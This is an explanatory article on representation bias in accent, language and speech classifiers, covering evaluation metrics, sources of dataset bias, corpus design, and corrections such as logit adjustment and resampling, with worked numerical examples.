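# Representation bias in speech classifiers: how under-sampled regions and speakers lead to unequal errors

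## How speech classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A speech classifier is a computer model that assigns a recording of someone talking one label from a fixed list, such as a list of accents (Scottish, Irish, Welsh) or languages (Hindi, Tamil, English). Developers train the model on a corpus, a collection of recordings that already have the right labels. Most corpora include many speakers from some regions and social groups and few from others. A model has representation bias if it works poorly for the people its corpus under-represents. Accent labels can be used to analyze speaker populations, check synthetic accented speech, and measure how unevenly other speech systems perform (Tseng, Quamer and colleagues, 2026, *AccentCL*). Those systems include ones that turn speech into text for captions and dictation, and they learn from recordings in much the same way.

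An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that is typical of a region, a social group or a first language. A dialect also differs in grammar and vocabulary, such as "lift" for "elevator". The University of Sheffield's *Dialectology* page and *Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of dialect classifiers for eleven language groups, both make this distinction. In engineering practice, the distinction blurs. Voxlect's English labels mix places (Scotland, Oceania) with first-language backgrounds (Slavic, Romance), and *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (He and Beigi, 2026) uses the speaker's first language as the accent label. Many labels come from speakers' own reports, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The label treated as correct therefore often records where the speaker comes from, and no phonetician has checked whether the recording matches it.

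### From waveform to label

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant. At the usual rate of 16,000 measurements a second, a ten-second clip contains 160,000 numbers. These are of little use for telling accents apart until they are organised.

The encoder, a neural network, converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors (shorter lists of numbers), each describing a brief stretch of sound. HuBERT, a widely used encoder, produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds, so the ten-second clip becomes 500 vectors. Developers rarely train an encoder from scratch for a single task and instead take one already pretrained on a very large body of speech. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that HuBERT is trained by hiding stretches of a recording and having the network predict which of 100 automatically derived sound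 categories belongs in each gap. This requires only audio, without transcripts or accent labels. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, was trained on 680,000 hours of speech paired with text, most of it English. Its encoder is now also a common starting point for accent work.

The label belongs to the whole recording, though, and there are 500 vectors. Pooling reduces them to one. The simplest method takes the average, position by position:

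r = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the encoder's vectors and r is the single vector that represents the recording. Tseng and colleagues use a weighted version, in which training determines how much each moment counts, and keep the spread of the vectors as well as the mean.

A small final component, the classification head, computes one score per label from r. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2.0 for Scottish, 1.0 for Irish and 0.1 for Welsh become 66%, 24% and 10%. The model outputs the label with the highest probability, in this case "Scottish". During training, the penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. In this example, the penalty is about 0.4 if the speaker is Scottish and about 2.3 if the speaker is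 Welsh. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights over many passes to reduce the average penalty.

In *SUPERB*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) set out a common framework for ten speech tasks, with one frozen encoder and a lightweight head for each task. Tseng and colleagues and Feng and colleagues also freeze the encoder, but Feng and colleagues insert small trainable additions. In all these designs, the result depends on both the very large collection of speech used to train the encoder and the much smaller labelled collection used to train the head. Either collection can contain little speech from a given region.

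### The speech tasks

Accent and dialect classification is the main case here. Language identification works the same way, with languages as the labels. Speaker verification decides whether two recordings are of the same person. Its usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of impostors the system accepts equals the share of genuine speakers it rejects.

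Transcription, also called automatic speech recognition, is not classification in the narrow sense, because its output is a string of words of any length rather than a label from a fixed list. However, the two use closely related methods. In the HuBERT-based transcriber that Jurafsky and Martin describe, there is no pooling, and the head picks one of 29 characters for every 20-millisecond vector. A simple rule then merges repeated characters and drops blanks to produce the text. Whisper instead generates the text piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the audio and the preceding text. Both systems learn from recordings paired with transcripts, just as an accent classifier learns from recordings paired with accent labels, so evidence about transcription is relevant to classifiers.

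### Speakers, utterances and test data

An utterance is one stretch of recorded speech, often a single sentence. One speaker may contribute a single utterance or a thousand, so a corpus can have many utterances but few speakers. L2-ARCTIC, a collection of non-native English that He and Beigi use, holds 26,867 utterances from 24 people, four for each of six first languages. That is more than 1,100 utterances per person.

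Scores have the same ambiguity because they can count speakers or utterances. In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) studied 500 German speakers from nine regions and averaged each person's read speech into one vector, so every speaker counts once. Feng and colleagues score utterances. An accuracy of 90% can therefore mean that nine in ten people or nine in ten utterances were classified correctly.

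To test a model on recordings it wasn't trained on, researchers set aside part of the corpus as test data and train only on the rest. Many also set aside validation data for choosing between versions of the model. They can divide the corpus by utterance, which may put the same speaker in both training and test data, or by speaker, which gives a speaker-disjoint test. He and Beigi train on three of the four speakers for each first language, test on the fourth, and repeat until each speaker has been the test speaker once. When a corpus has no ready-made test set, Feng and colleagues hold out a random 20% of its speakers.

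A cross-corpus test is a stricter check that uses recordings from a collection not used in training. The microphones, the texts and how speakers were recruited are then all likely to differ from the training data.

### Counting a classifier's errors

Suppose a test set has 95 recordings of a common accent and 5 of a rare one, and a lazy classifier labels everything "common".

| True accent | Labelled common | Labelled rare | Recall |
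|---|---|---|---|
| Common (95 recordings) | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| Rare (5 recordings) | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose a test set has 95 recordings of a common accent and 5 of a rare one, and a classifier labels all 100 as the common accent. Its accuracy, the share of all recordings labeled correctly, is 95%. Recall is the share of a class's recordings that the classifier labels correctly, which is 100% for the common accent and 0% for the rare one. Accuracy is the average of these recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set (0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%). Errors on a class with 5% of the recordings can therefore lower accuracy by at most five percentage points.

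Balanced accuracy averages recall across classes, counting each class equally. Some papers call it unweighted average recall. A classifier that always predicts the same one of two labels scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin would give on average.

Macro-F1 also looks at the mistake from the other side. Precision is the share of the assignments to a class that are right, and F1 combines it with recall:

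F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The lazy classifier has an F1 of 0.97 on the common accent. It never assigns the rare accent, so its F1 on that class is 0 by convention, and its macro-F1 is 0.49.

A more useful classifier gets 85 of the 95 common recordings right and 4 of the 5 rare ones. Its accuracy is 89%, which makes it the worse of the two by that measure, but its balanced accuracy is 85%. However, it puts the rare label on 14 recordings, and only 4 of those are correct. This lowers the rare accent's F1 to 0.42 and the macro-F1 to 0.68. Which figure matters more depends on what the labels are for. High recall helps someone searching an archive for speakers of the rare accent, but anyone using the labels to count those speakers would get nearly three times the true number.

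Published results show the same pattern in milder form. Perez-Toro and colleagues compared ten representations, and the best, Whisper's, reached an accuracy of 0.568 on the nine German regions but a balanced accuracy of 0.489. Recall ranged from 0.65 for Bavarian, which had 100 speakers, to 0.10 for South Franconian, which had 13. The South Franconian figure is rough because each test split contained 30% of speakers, or about four people from that region. For French, Feng and colleagues report 87.0% accuracy with Whisper's large model but a macro-F1 of only 0.712.

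Balanced accuracy can also be higher than accuracy. When Tseng and colleagues tested two earlier classifiers on five broad English accents, one of them, CommonAccent, had 56.0% accuracy and 48.3% balanced accuracy, while the Voxlect model had 64.8% and 65.8%. Balanced accuracy is higher when a model does better on the smaller classes than on the larger ones.

The number of labels also affects accuracy, so scores from different label sets are not comparable. On the same German recordings, Whisper's balanced accuracy rose from 0.489 with nine regions to 0.767 with three and 0.835 with two. Random guessing would give 0.11, 0.33 and 0.50, so part of the rise comes from better odds of guessing correctly.

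### Counting errors in a transcript

For transcription the standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A person transcribes the recording, software lines up the machine's transcript with the human one so as to need the fewest corrections, and the corrections fall into three types: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N for the number of words in the human transcript,

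WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the boat left the harbour at noon" and the machine transcribes it as "the boat left harbour at new moon". The transcript omits the second "the" (one deletion), replaces "noon" with "moon" (one substitution), and adds "new" (one insertion). Three errors over the seven words spoken give a word error rate (WER) of 43%.

Unlike recall or accuracy, word error rate is better when it is lower, and it can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain any number of inserted words. Every word counts equally, so omitting "the" raises the rate as much as omitting "noon", even though "noon" usually matters more to the meaning. Researchers usually normalise both transcripts first so that differences such as "I'm" and "I am", or British and American spellings, don't count as errors. Jurafsky and Martin give rates from around 2023–24 of 1.4% for clean English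 audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones.

### Region as answer, region as attribute

An accent classifier predicts a speaker's region, whereas a transcription system should transcribe speech equally well whatever region the speaker is from. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran interviews from five US sites through five commercial transcription systems. The systems did not output the interviewees' race or city, but the researchers used both to group the word error rates afterwards.

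*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, uses Y for the correct output for a recording and G for the speaker's group. In transcription, Y is the text and G might be the speaker's region. The two can vary independently, so a Bavarian and a Saxon can read the same sentence and we can compare the errors in their transcripts. In accent classification by region, Y and G are the same. No Bavarian recording has the same correct answer as a Saxon one, so a comparison between regions has to compare the recall of different labels. Other attributes, such as sex, are still separate from Y, so Perez-Toro and colleagues could evaluate their German classifier for each sex. It scored 0.49 for men and 0.43 for women.

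A language identifier can mistake a speaker's accent for the language being spoken. When a native Hindi speaker talks in English, a language identifier should output "English", while a first-language accent classifier should output "Hindi". Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that language identifiers often output the speaker's native language, or a related one, instead of the language being spoken. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, ran one large identifier on three collections of non-native English. It labelled 93% of the clips as English in one collection, 57% in another, and 14% in Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented English.

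A classifier's predictions can also supply the attribute used to group another system's errors. Feng and colleagues used their dialect classifier to label German and Mandarin test recordings, kept those with a predicted probability above 0.7, and compared a separate transcription model's WER across the predicted dialects. The trends closely matched those from the true labels, with standard Mandarin transcribed more accurately than the regional varieties. This method is useful when a corpus has no dialect labels, but the audit then depends on the classifier's recall for each dialect, because speakers whose dialect it misses are either counted in another group's error rate or dropped from the comparison.

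## What representation bias means, and what it does not

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) classifies the ways a machine-learning system can harm people, from data collection to use. It defines representation bias as occurring when the sample used to build a model under-represents some part of the population and the model then generalises poorly to some of the people it serves. Both conditions must hold, so a corpus with few Welsh speakers does not lead to representation bias if the model handles Welsh speech as well as any other. If the model does badly on Welsh speech despite having plenty of Welsh speakers in its corpus, the problem has another cause.

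Under-representation can arise in several ways. Developers may target the wrong population. For example, data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later. Their sampling may also reach only some people. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of smartphone apps, which miss many older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones. Finally, a group may be small. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, even a perfect random sample will give the model less data about them.

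A small group can therefore suffer representation bias without any sampling bias. In the earlier version's notation, P is the true distribution of the data and P̂ is the distribution in the training set. There is selection bias in the usual statistical sense if the two differ, so that a measure of divergence D(P̂‖P) is above zero. Representation bias can occur even when D(P̂‖P) = 0.

### Other kinds of bias

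Suresh and Guttag separate representation bias from six other problems because they need different fixes. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. The model improves after she adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains it. A co-worker trains a hiring model on human ratings of candidates, finds that it rarely recommends women, and adds many more women to the data. The model doesn't improve, because the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

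The hiring model suffers from measurement bias because its label is a poor stand-in for what it is supposed to measure. Speech corpora have this problem too. VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube, used citizenship taken from Wikipedia as a sign of accent. Hutiri and Ding (2022) object in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* that citizens of one country can have many accents, and that India alone has seven languages with more than 50 million first-language speakers each.

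Historical bias can exist even when sampling and measurement are perfect, because the data reflect an unfair world. Some companies, including HireVue, use voice data to screen job applicants. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, argue that a model trained on interviews with successful applicants learns employers' existing ideas of how a professional sounds. According to an independent audit, HireVue's training data are balanced by race, gender, region and job title, but this balance does not correct those ideas.

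Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like another English speaker's "pin", so a transcription model with a single rule for that vowel will get one of the words wrong. A model's design can also widen performance gaps between groups, which Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. When Hutiri and Ding compared two speaker-verification models, the smaller one had a wider performance gap between men and women from the UK, the US and Ireland, but a narrower one between Norwegian men and women.

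Evaluation bias comes from the test data or the choice of score. Researchers still test systems on TIMIT and Switchboard, two American corpora from around 1990 that under-represent African American English. A system can do well on both and still fail speakers of that variety without anyone noticing. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something its makers did not plan for. Hutiri and Ding give the example of a speaker verifier that passed tests on random pairs of celebrities and is then used to tell apart members of one family.

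### Nationality and gender in VoxCeleb

Hutiri and Ding looked for the seven kinds of bias in the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge, a public competition, and reported finding all of them. They tested two baseline models that the organisers had released. Both were trained on VoxCeleb 2, which has nearly a million utterances by 5,994 speakers, of whom 61% are men and 29% are American, the largest nationality. The test recordings came from VoxCeleb 1, a separate set of 1,251 celebrities. The figures below come from a version of the test in which both recordings in each pair are of people of the same gender and nationality, and 67% of the speakers are American.

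Instead of the equal error rate, Hutiri and Ding used a cost that puts far more weight on accepting impostors than on rejecting genuine speakers:

cost = 0.95 × false acceptance rate + 0.05 × false rejection rate

They set the acceptance threshold where the overall cost was lowest, then divided each group's cost by the overall cost. A ratio above 1 means that the group does worse than average. Some of the results for the larger model were:

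| Group | Speakers in the test | Cost relative to overall |
|---|---|---|
| Irish women | 5 | 0.71 |
| Canadian men | 29 | 0.73 |
| US men | 431 | 0.84 |
| US women | 368 | 0.92 |
| UK men | 127 | 0.95 |
| Indian men | 15 | 1.22 |
| Canadian women | 25 | 1.45 |
| UK women | 88 | 1.46 |
| Norwegian men | 13 | 2.57 |
| Indian women | 11 | 2.58 |

Seven of the nine groups of women did worse than average, and six of the nine groups of men did better. Hutiri and Ding write that every group of women except Americans did worse, but their table shows that Irish women did much better than average. Only five of the speakers were Irish women, so that result may be chance.

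Indian women fared worst, with a false acceptance rate 13 times the reference rate, which makes it much easier for an impostor to pass as one of them. Hutiri and Ding describe the reference as the overall average, but it is more likely the rate for American men, because their ratios are exactly 1 for both kinds of error even though their detection cost is 16% below average.

Hutiri and Ding conclude that the model fits the dominant group in its training data, American speakers, but their results only loosely support this. Canadian men did better than American men, and women were not scarce in the training data, where they made up over a third of the speakers. The shared threshold explains some of the gap, but not most of it. With a threshold of their own, Indian women's detection cost would fall by a fifth and still be about twice the overall figure. Hutiri and Ding used the models as black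 boxes and never retrained one on a different mix of speakers, so their audit shows that the gaps exist, but not how much representation bias or any of the other six sources contributed to them.

In a 2013 evaluation, all 12 speaker-recognition systems did worse for women, with error rates 49% higher on average. Hutiri and Ding criticize earlier researchers for attributing this solely to a training set with two men for every woman and not investigating further.

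### What should a corpus represent?

Calling a group under-represented assumes a standard for how much data should come from it. Researchers use at least three standards: data in proportion to the group's share of the population, the same amount of data for every group, and enough data for the model to learn the group's speech.

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines a sample as representative if key characteristics occur in it in similar proportions to the population. The statistician Anders Kiaer proposed this idea to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 and spoke of an "approximate miniature" of the population, as Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. Its advantage is that the average over such a sample estimates the average over the population, so a proportional test set can estimate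 how often a system will fail across all its users.

Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match the population on every characteristic at once. Since Jerzy Neyman's work in the 1930s, statisticians have also accepted samples that deliberately include extra people from some groups, provided they know each person's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly.

For *STT4SG-350*, a corpus of 343 hours of Swiss German from 316 speakers, Plüss, Deriu and colleagues (2023) chose to collect equal amounts of speech from seven dialect regions. The regions' German-speaking populations range from about 100,000 in Valais to 1.6 million in Zurich, but each region has 44 to 53 hours of speech from 43 to 47 speakers. A proportional corpus of the same size would have about 97 speakers from Zurich and 6 from Valais. Markl and McNulty defend the same principle, writing that to avoid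 unequal errors, data from different groups would have to be "balanced rather than merely representative" of a skewed population.

Deciding which groups should have equal amounts of data is difficult. A corpus with equal hours for seven regions can still be unbalanced by age, and this one has nobody over 80. Balancing more attributes at once soon leaves too few people in each group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, cite an attempt to balance the image collection ImageNet that was limited to one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures in each category. They contrast the miniature, which preserves the population's proportions, with coverage, a looser ideal that requires only that every relevant part of the population appear, in any proportion.

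*Representation Matters* (2021) treats dataset design as part of the learning procedure. Under this approach, developers decide what the model should achieve, then work out what training data it needs. Neither a group's share of the population nor an equal share is automatically the right target. The amount of data needed may also vary a lot from case to case. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that a group's share of the training data is crucial to its results in some cases and makes no difference in others, and that the separability of the groups in the model's internal representations predicts which. Developers therefore have to find out how much data is enough by experiment, because census figures can't tell them. The same paper warns that its result could become an excuse for not collecting data from marginalised groups.

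Suresh and Guttag's definition is closest to the "enough to learn" sense of representative, since it requires that the model work poorly for some speakers. Test sets serve a different purpose from training sets. Sampling regions by their share of the population makes sense for measuring overall accuracy, while equal amounts of data from each region make sense for comparing regions.

### Three hard cases

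A proportional sample of 520 German-speaking Swiss would include about ten people from Valais. That matches the canton's share of the population, but by Suresh and Guttag's standard there is still representation bias if ten speakers are too few and the model does worse on people from Valais. Perez-Toro and colleagues found very low recall for thinly sampled South Franconian, which suggests that this concern is real.

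Representation bias is a useful term only if researchers count the speakers and measure the errors separately, then check whether adding speakers reduces the errors. If "too few" speakers just means "so few that the model fails", under-representation explains every failure by definition.

A region may be missing from the training data but have an accent close to one that is included. A transcription system trained on recordings of the neighbouring accent may still work well for the region's speakers, and then there is no representation bias against them. An accent classifier can't label these speakers correctly if their region is also missing from its list of labels.

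Something similar may have happened with the dialect of Grisons, in eastern Switzerland, which had little coverage rather than none. The *2nd Swiss German Speech to Standard German Text Shared Task* (2023) describes a competition to turn Grisons speech into written Standard German. Of the two Swiss German training corpora it describes, one had 6 hours from Grisons out of 200 and the other had 11 out of 34. The baseline system scored 70.1 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a text matches a reference version. Plüss and colleagues report an earlier best score of 64.0 on the test set of the 200-hour corpus, which covers all the major regions. The comparison is rough because the systems and test sentences differ, but the technology does not appear to have been failing Grisons. Recordings of other Swiss dialects probably helped.

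Errors can also be unequal when the data is balanced. *Swiss German Speech to Text system evaluation* (2022) ran several systems, some of them commercial, on a test set with the same amount of speech from each of the seven regions. The evaluators expected the dialects closest to Standard German to score best. But central Switzerland, which has some very strong rural dialects, scored best with every system but one. They suspect that they recruited too few people from the countryside, since townspeople are easier to find and often have a milder dialect. If so, the corpus was balanced between regions but not within them. The result also doesn't account for the training data, and balancing a test set by region can reveal a gap but not prevent one.

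Speaking style can also unbalance a corpus. Markl and McNulty describe a 2005 study of broadcast news by Adda-Decker and Lamel, in which transcription was more accurate for women than for men. The women were more often newsreaders and interviewers speaking formally, while the men were more often interviewees speaking spontaneously. Including equal amounts of speech from men and women would not have removed this difference in style.

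### Where the gaps come from

Corpus builders tend to record whoever is nearby. TIMIT was meant to cover eight major dialects of American English with 630 speakers, but most of those speakers worked for Texas Instruments in Dallas, which collected the recordings. The Swiss team had a recruitment platform for its training data but found half its speakers by other means, including universities, high schools and personal contacts, and people in their twenties were over-represented. Recruiting speakers from Valais and Grisons took particular effort, and the team could not find any men from Valais for the test set.

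Volunteer recordings are skewed in a different way. Mozilla's Common Voice lets anyone read sentences aloud on a website, which favours people with free time, a good connection and an interest in such projects. Only 15% of contributors to its English corpus identified themselves as female, and most didn't state their accent, so its coverage of accents is unknown. A few volunteers can also supply much of the data. In the 200-hour Swiss corpus, three of around 4,000 speakers supplied 23% of the recordings. But volunteering has worked well for some languages that companies neglect, such as Kabyle, a Berber language with 7 million speakers and a sizeable Common Voice corpus.

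Speech data collected from web video over-represents famous people. VoxCeleb's list of speakers began with the most-searched names in two databases, and software then kept only the clips in which it recognised the celebrity's face. Hutiri and Ding point out that any group whose faces the software recognises badly will also be missing from the voice data. Companies that train on their own customers' recordings have a similar problem. Their data leaves out people who don't buy the product, so even a sample that accurately represents their customers can represent the public poorly.

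Some gaps are closer to deliberate. Markl and McNulty repeat a story from a 2019 book by Ruha Benjamin, in which a speech researcher at Apple asked in 2015 why the company was developing Siri for Singapore English but not for African American English. The supervisor replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." This is one person's recollection, but it fits the wider pattern of Siri's coverage, which included Indian and Singaporean English but no language indigenous to Africa, the Americas or the Indian subcontinent.

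### Corpus builders as language planners

Markl and McNulty argue that building a corpus is a form of "language management", whether or not the builders realise it. Sociolinguists use this term for attempts to change how people use or think about language, such as a school's choice of which grammar to teach. The speech of powerful groups already passes for the standard, and builders collect it because it is convenient or because those speakers are good customers. The resulting systems work best for that speech, which confirms its status. Builders who have no policy on dialects still favour the prestige variety by default.

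Most of that chain is easy to document, but there is less evidence for the last link, from better performance to higher status. Lin and colleagues cite research in which people had to change the way they spoke to get a usable response from a machine, and took this as a sign that the technology was not built for them. That is a real burden on those speakers, but it doesn't show that anyone else has come to think less of their accent.

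Markl and McNulty want speech corpora to be public infrastructure that communities help design and governments help fund. Iceland, Estonia and Wales already fund speech technology in their own languages. Markl and McNulty are wary of just asking neglected groups for more recordings, because that leaves the work to the people the technology serves worst, who may disagree about how, or whether, they want their speech included.

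Lin and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all the terms used to describe representation. Engineers who think of bias as only an imbalance in a dataset will correct the imbalance and miss the social power that produced it. A company could buy a few hundred hours of recorded African American English, close the gap in its error rates and consider the matter settled. But the same people would still decide what to record next time, and an employer could still mark down an applicant for the accent that the machine now transcribes correctly.

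The objection is fair to much of the talk about "biased data". Suresh and Guttag partly share it, because they think the phrase treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it. But the narrower term "representation bias" is still useful because it refers to the part of the problem that more recordings could fix. Speakers whose words are misrecognized would benefit from fixing that part soon, whether or not their accent gains prestige.

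## How scarce examples turn into errors

When a corpus contains few examples of an accent, a classifier tends to misidentify it for two reasons. The classifier learns that the accent is unlikely, so it chooses a more common label whenever the sound is ambiguous. It also estimates poorly how the accent sounds, because a handful of recordings can't cover the range of people who have it. Simple arithmetic can correct most of the preference for common labels, but only more varied recordings can fix the poor estimate.

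### The class prior

A label's class prior is its share of the training examples. Bayes' rule shows how it affects the classifier's answer. For a recording x and an accent y,

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

P(y | x) is the probability that the speaker has accent y, given the recording. P(x | y), the likelihood, measures how typical the recording is of that accent, and P(y) is the class prior. P(x) is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect which label is most probable. The usual training penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match P(y | x) in the training corpus. A well-trained model therefore reproduces the corpus's priors.

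With two accents, dividing one version of the rule by the other gives

P(rare | x) / P(common | x) = [P(x | rare) / P(x | common)] × [P(rare) / P(common)]

If 95% of the training recordings have the common accent and 5% the rare one, the ratio of rare to common is 1/19. The classifier then labels a recording as rare only if it is more than 19 times as typical of the rare accent as of the common one.

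Suppose the classifier uses a single measurement, such as the quality of one vowel. Among speakers with the common accent it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Among speakers with the rare accent the mean is +1 and the spread is the same. The likelihood ratio for these two curves is e²ˣ, so the classifier outputs "rare" when

e²ˣ > 19, or x > ln(19) / 2 ≈ 1.47

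The average speaker with the rare accent measures 1, which is below the threshold. Speakers with the rare accent are 7.4 times as likely to produce that value as speakers with the common one, but the classifier still assigns only a 28% chance that the speaker has the rare accent. With equal priors, the threshold would be 0, halfway between the two means.

| | Priors of 95 to 5 | Equal priors |
|---|---|---|
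| Threshold | 1.47 | 0 |
| Recall, rare accent | 32% | 84% |
| Recall, common accent | 99% | 84% |
| Accuracy when 5% of speakers are rare | 96% | 84% |
| Share of "rare" labels that are right | 71% | 22% |

In a test set of 1,000 recordings, 50 of them rare, moving the threshold from 1.47 to 0 gets 26 more rare recordings right and 144 more common ones wrong. The size of the training corpus doesn't affect these results, because the example assumes the classifier has the exact curves. With the threshold at 1.47, ten million training recordings in the same proportions would still give a rare recall of 32%.

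A skewed prior lowers recall most for an accent that resembles a much more common one. When the two accents are further apart, with means of −2 and +2, the same 95-to-5 prior leaves recall for the rare accent at 90%.

In a neural network the skew can appear at the very first training step. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, analyse a simplified starting state in which every label has the same probability and every feature the same positive value. The first change to a label's weights is then proportional to

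(number of labels × examples with this label) − total examples

Suppose a classifier is trained on 95 recordings of a common accent and 5 of a rare one, and each recording at first raises its own label's score by one unit and lowers the other's by one. The net change is +90 for the common label and −90 for the rare one, so the classifier favors the common label before it has learned anything about how either accent sounds.

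### When a skewed prior is right

If 5% of the system's users will have the rare accent and all mistakes are equally serious, 1.47 is the best threshold. The classifier makes about 40 mistakes per 1,000 recordings at that threshold, compared with 159 at a threshold of 0. A company that routes calls by accent and cares only about the total number of misrouted calls should keep the 1.47 threshold.

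But corpus shares often reflect who was easy to record, and a threshold based on them can reduce accuracy as well as fairness. Suppose 20% of callers have the rare accent, but only 5% of speakers in the corpus do. The threshold set for the corpus then gives 86% accuracy and 32% recall for the rare accent. A threshold of 0.69, set for the callers' 80-to-20 prior, raises accuracy to 89% and recall to 62%.

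The skewed prior is also wrong when missing a rare speaker is worse than a false alarm, or when the aim is to do equally well on every region. Even when the prior exactly matches the mix of speakers in use, minimising total errors is unfair to the minority. At the 1.47 threshold, the classifier mislabels 68% of rare speakers and under 1% of common ones.

### Logit adjustment, weighting and resampling

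The classification head's raw score for a label, before softmax, is its logit. Because softmax is exponential, this score equals ln P(x | y) + ln P(y) in a well-trained model, plus a constant that is the same for all labels. Subtracting the logarithm of the prior leaves only the likelihood:

adjusted score = score − τ × ln P(y)

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) developed this old idea for neural networks. The strength τ is 1 in the derivation. In the example, ln 0.05 is −3.00 and ln 0.95 is −0.05, so subtracting these logs adds 3.00 points to the rare label's score and 0.05 to the common label's. The difference of 2.94, or ln 19, moves the threshold from 1.47 to exactly 0. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that with two labels, logit adjustment is the same as moving the threshold.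 With more labels, logit adjustment picks the accent under which the recording is most likely, which maximises balanced accuracy if the model's probabilities are right.

Developers can also replace the corpus's prior with the one they expect in use, by subtracting the logarithm of the old prior and adding that of the new one. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes this swap and stresses that it needs calibrated scores, meaning that predictions given a 70% probability should be correct 70% of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, which is why Menon and colleagues allow τ to differ from 1. The swap also requires knowing the prior in use, which may change. On a phone line, for example, the mix of callers may vary from month to month.

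A second version applies the adjustment during training by adding τ × ln P(y) to each score before computing the penalty. The finished model then uses its unadjusted scores. When the two labels' scores are equal, the adjustment raises the penalty on a rare recording from 0.69 to 3.00 and lowers the penalty on a common one to 0.05. Training therefore pushes the rare label's score further above the common label's on rare recordings. Developers should use only one version, because applying both would push the threshold in the example to −1.47 and cut the common accent's recall to 32%.

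A more familiar remedy, inverse-frequency weighting, multiplies each example's penalty by 1/P(y), so that one rare recording counts as much as 19 common ones. With enough data and overlapping accents, it gives the same threshold of 0. Menon and colleagues object that a large network can often fit its training set perfectly. The penalties are then zero, so multiplying them by the weights has little effect.

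Resampling changes how often training uses each recording. Oversampling repeats rare recordings, and undersampling drops common ones. To balance a corpus of 95 common and 5 rare recordings, undersampling would discard 90 of the 100. Oversampling keeps every recording, but the model trains on the same few rare speakers repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues argue that both methods reduce the diversity of the training data, which often harms the model's internal representations.

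Most of the direct comparisons use images. Menon and colleagues began with a two-feature version of the example above, with 5% rare cases and 10,000 training examples. Their adjusted loss came close to the lowest possible balanced error (100% minus balanced accuracy). They then used image collections in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. With ten classes, adjusting the finished model cut the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%, or to 19.1% with the best τ. With 100 classes, training with the adjusted loss cut it from 61.6% to 56.1%.

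*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares logit adjustment with resampling on a similar 100-class collection. All three runs also varied the training images with the same technique.

| Method | Accuracy, all classes | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
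| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rare classes by nearly eight points and lowered it on the common ones by about two. Using both methods added another five points on the rare classes but lost almost 14 on the common ones. None of the three setups classified even a third of the rare-class images correctly, so much of the error on rare classes must come from something other than the prior.

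### Estimation error

A classifier has to estimate what an accent sounds like from the recordings it has. To show what happens when there are few, this version of the example uses 100 independent measurements per recording instead of one. The true centres of the two accents are still two units apart, so a classifier given the exact centres would again score 84% on both. The classifier here has plenty of recordings of the common accent, but it has to estimate the rare accent's centre by averaging the recordings it has of that accent, each from a different speaker. It assigns each new recording to the nearer centre, which is equivalent to using equal priors.

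| Rare training recordings | Recall, rare accent | Recall, common accent | Both recalls after the best threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 100 | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| 25 | 50% | 92% | 76% |
| 10 | 21% | 97% | 70% |

Recall for the rare accent collapses even though the prior no longer favours the common one. With 25 recordings, the estimate for each measurement is only slightly off, but the errors add up across 100 measurements. The estimated centre ends up about two units from the true one, which is as far as the accents are from each other. It partly reflects quirks of those 25 people that the next speaker of the accent doesn't share.

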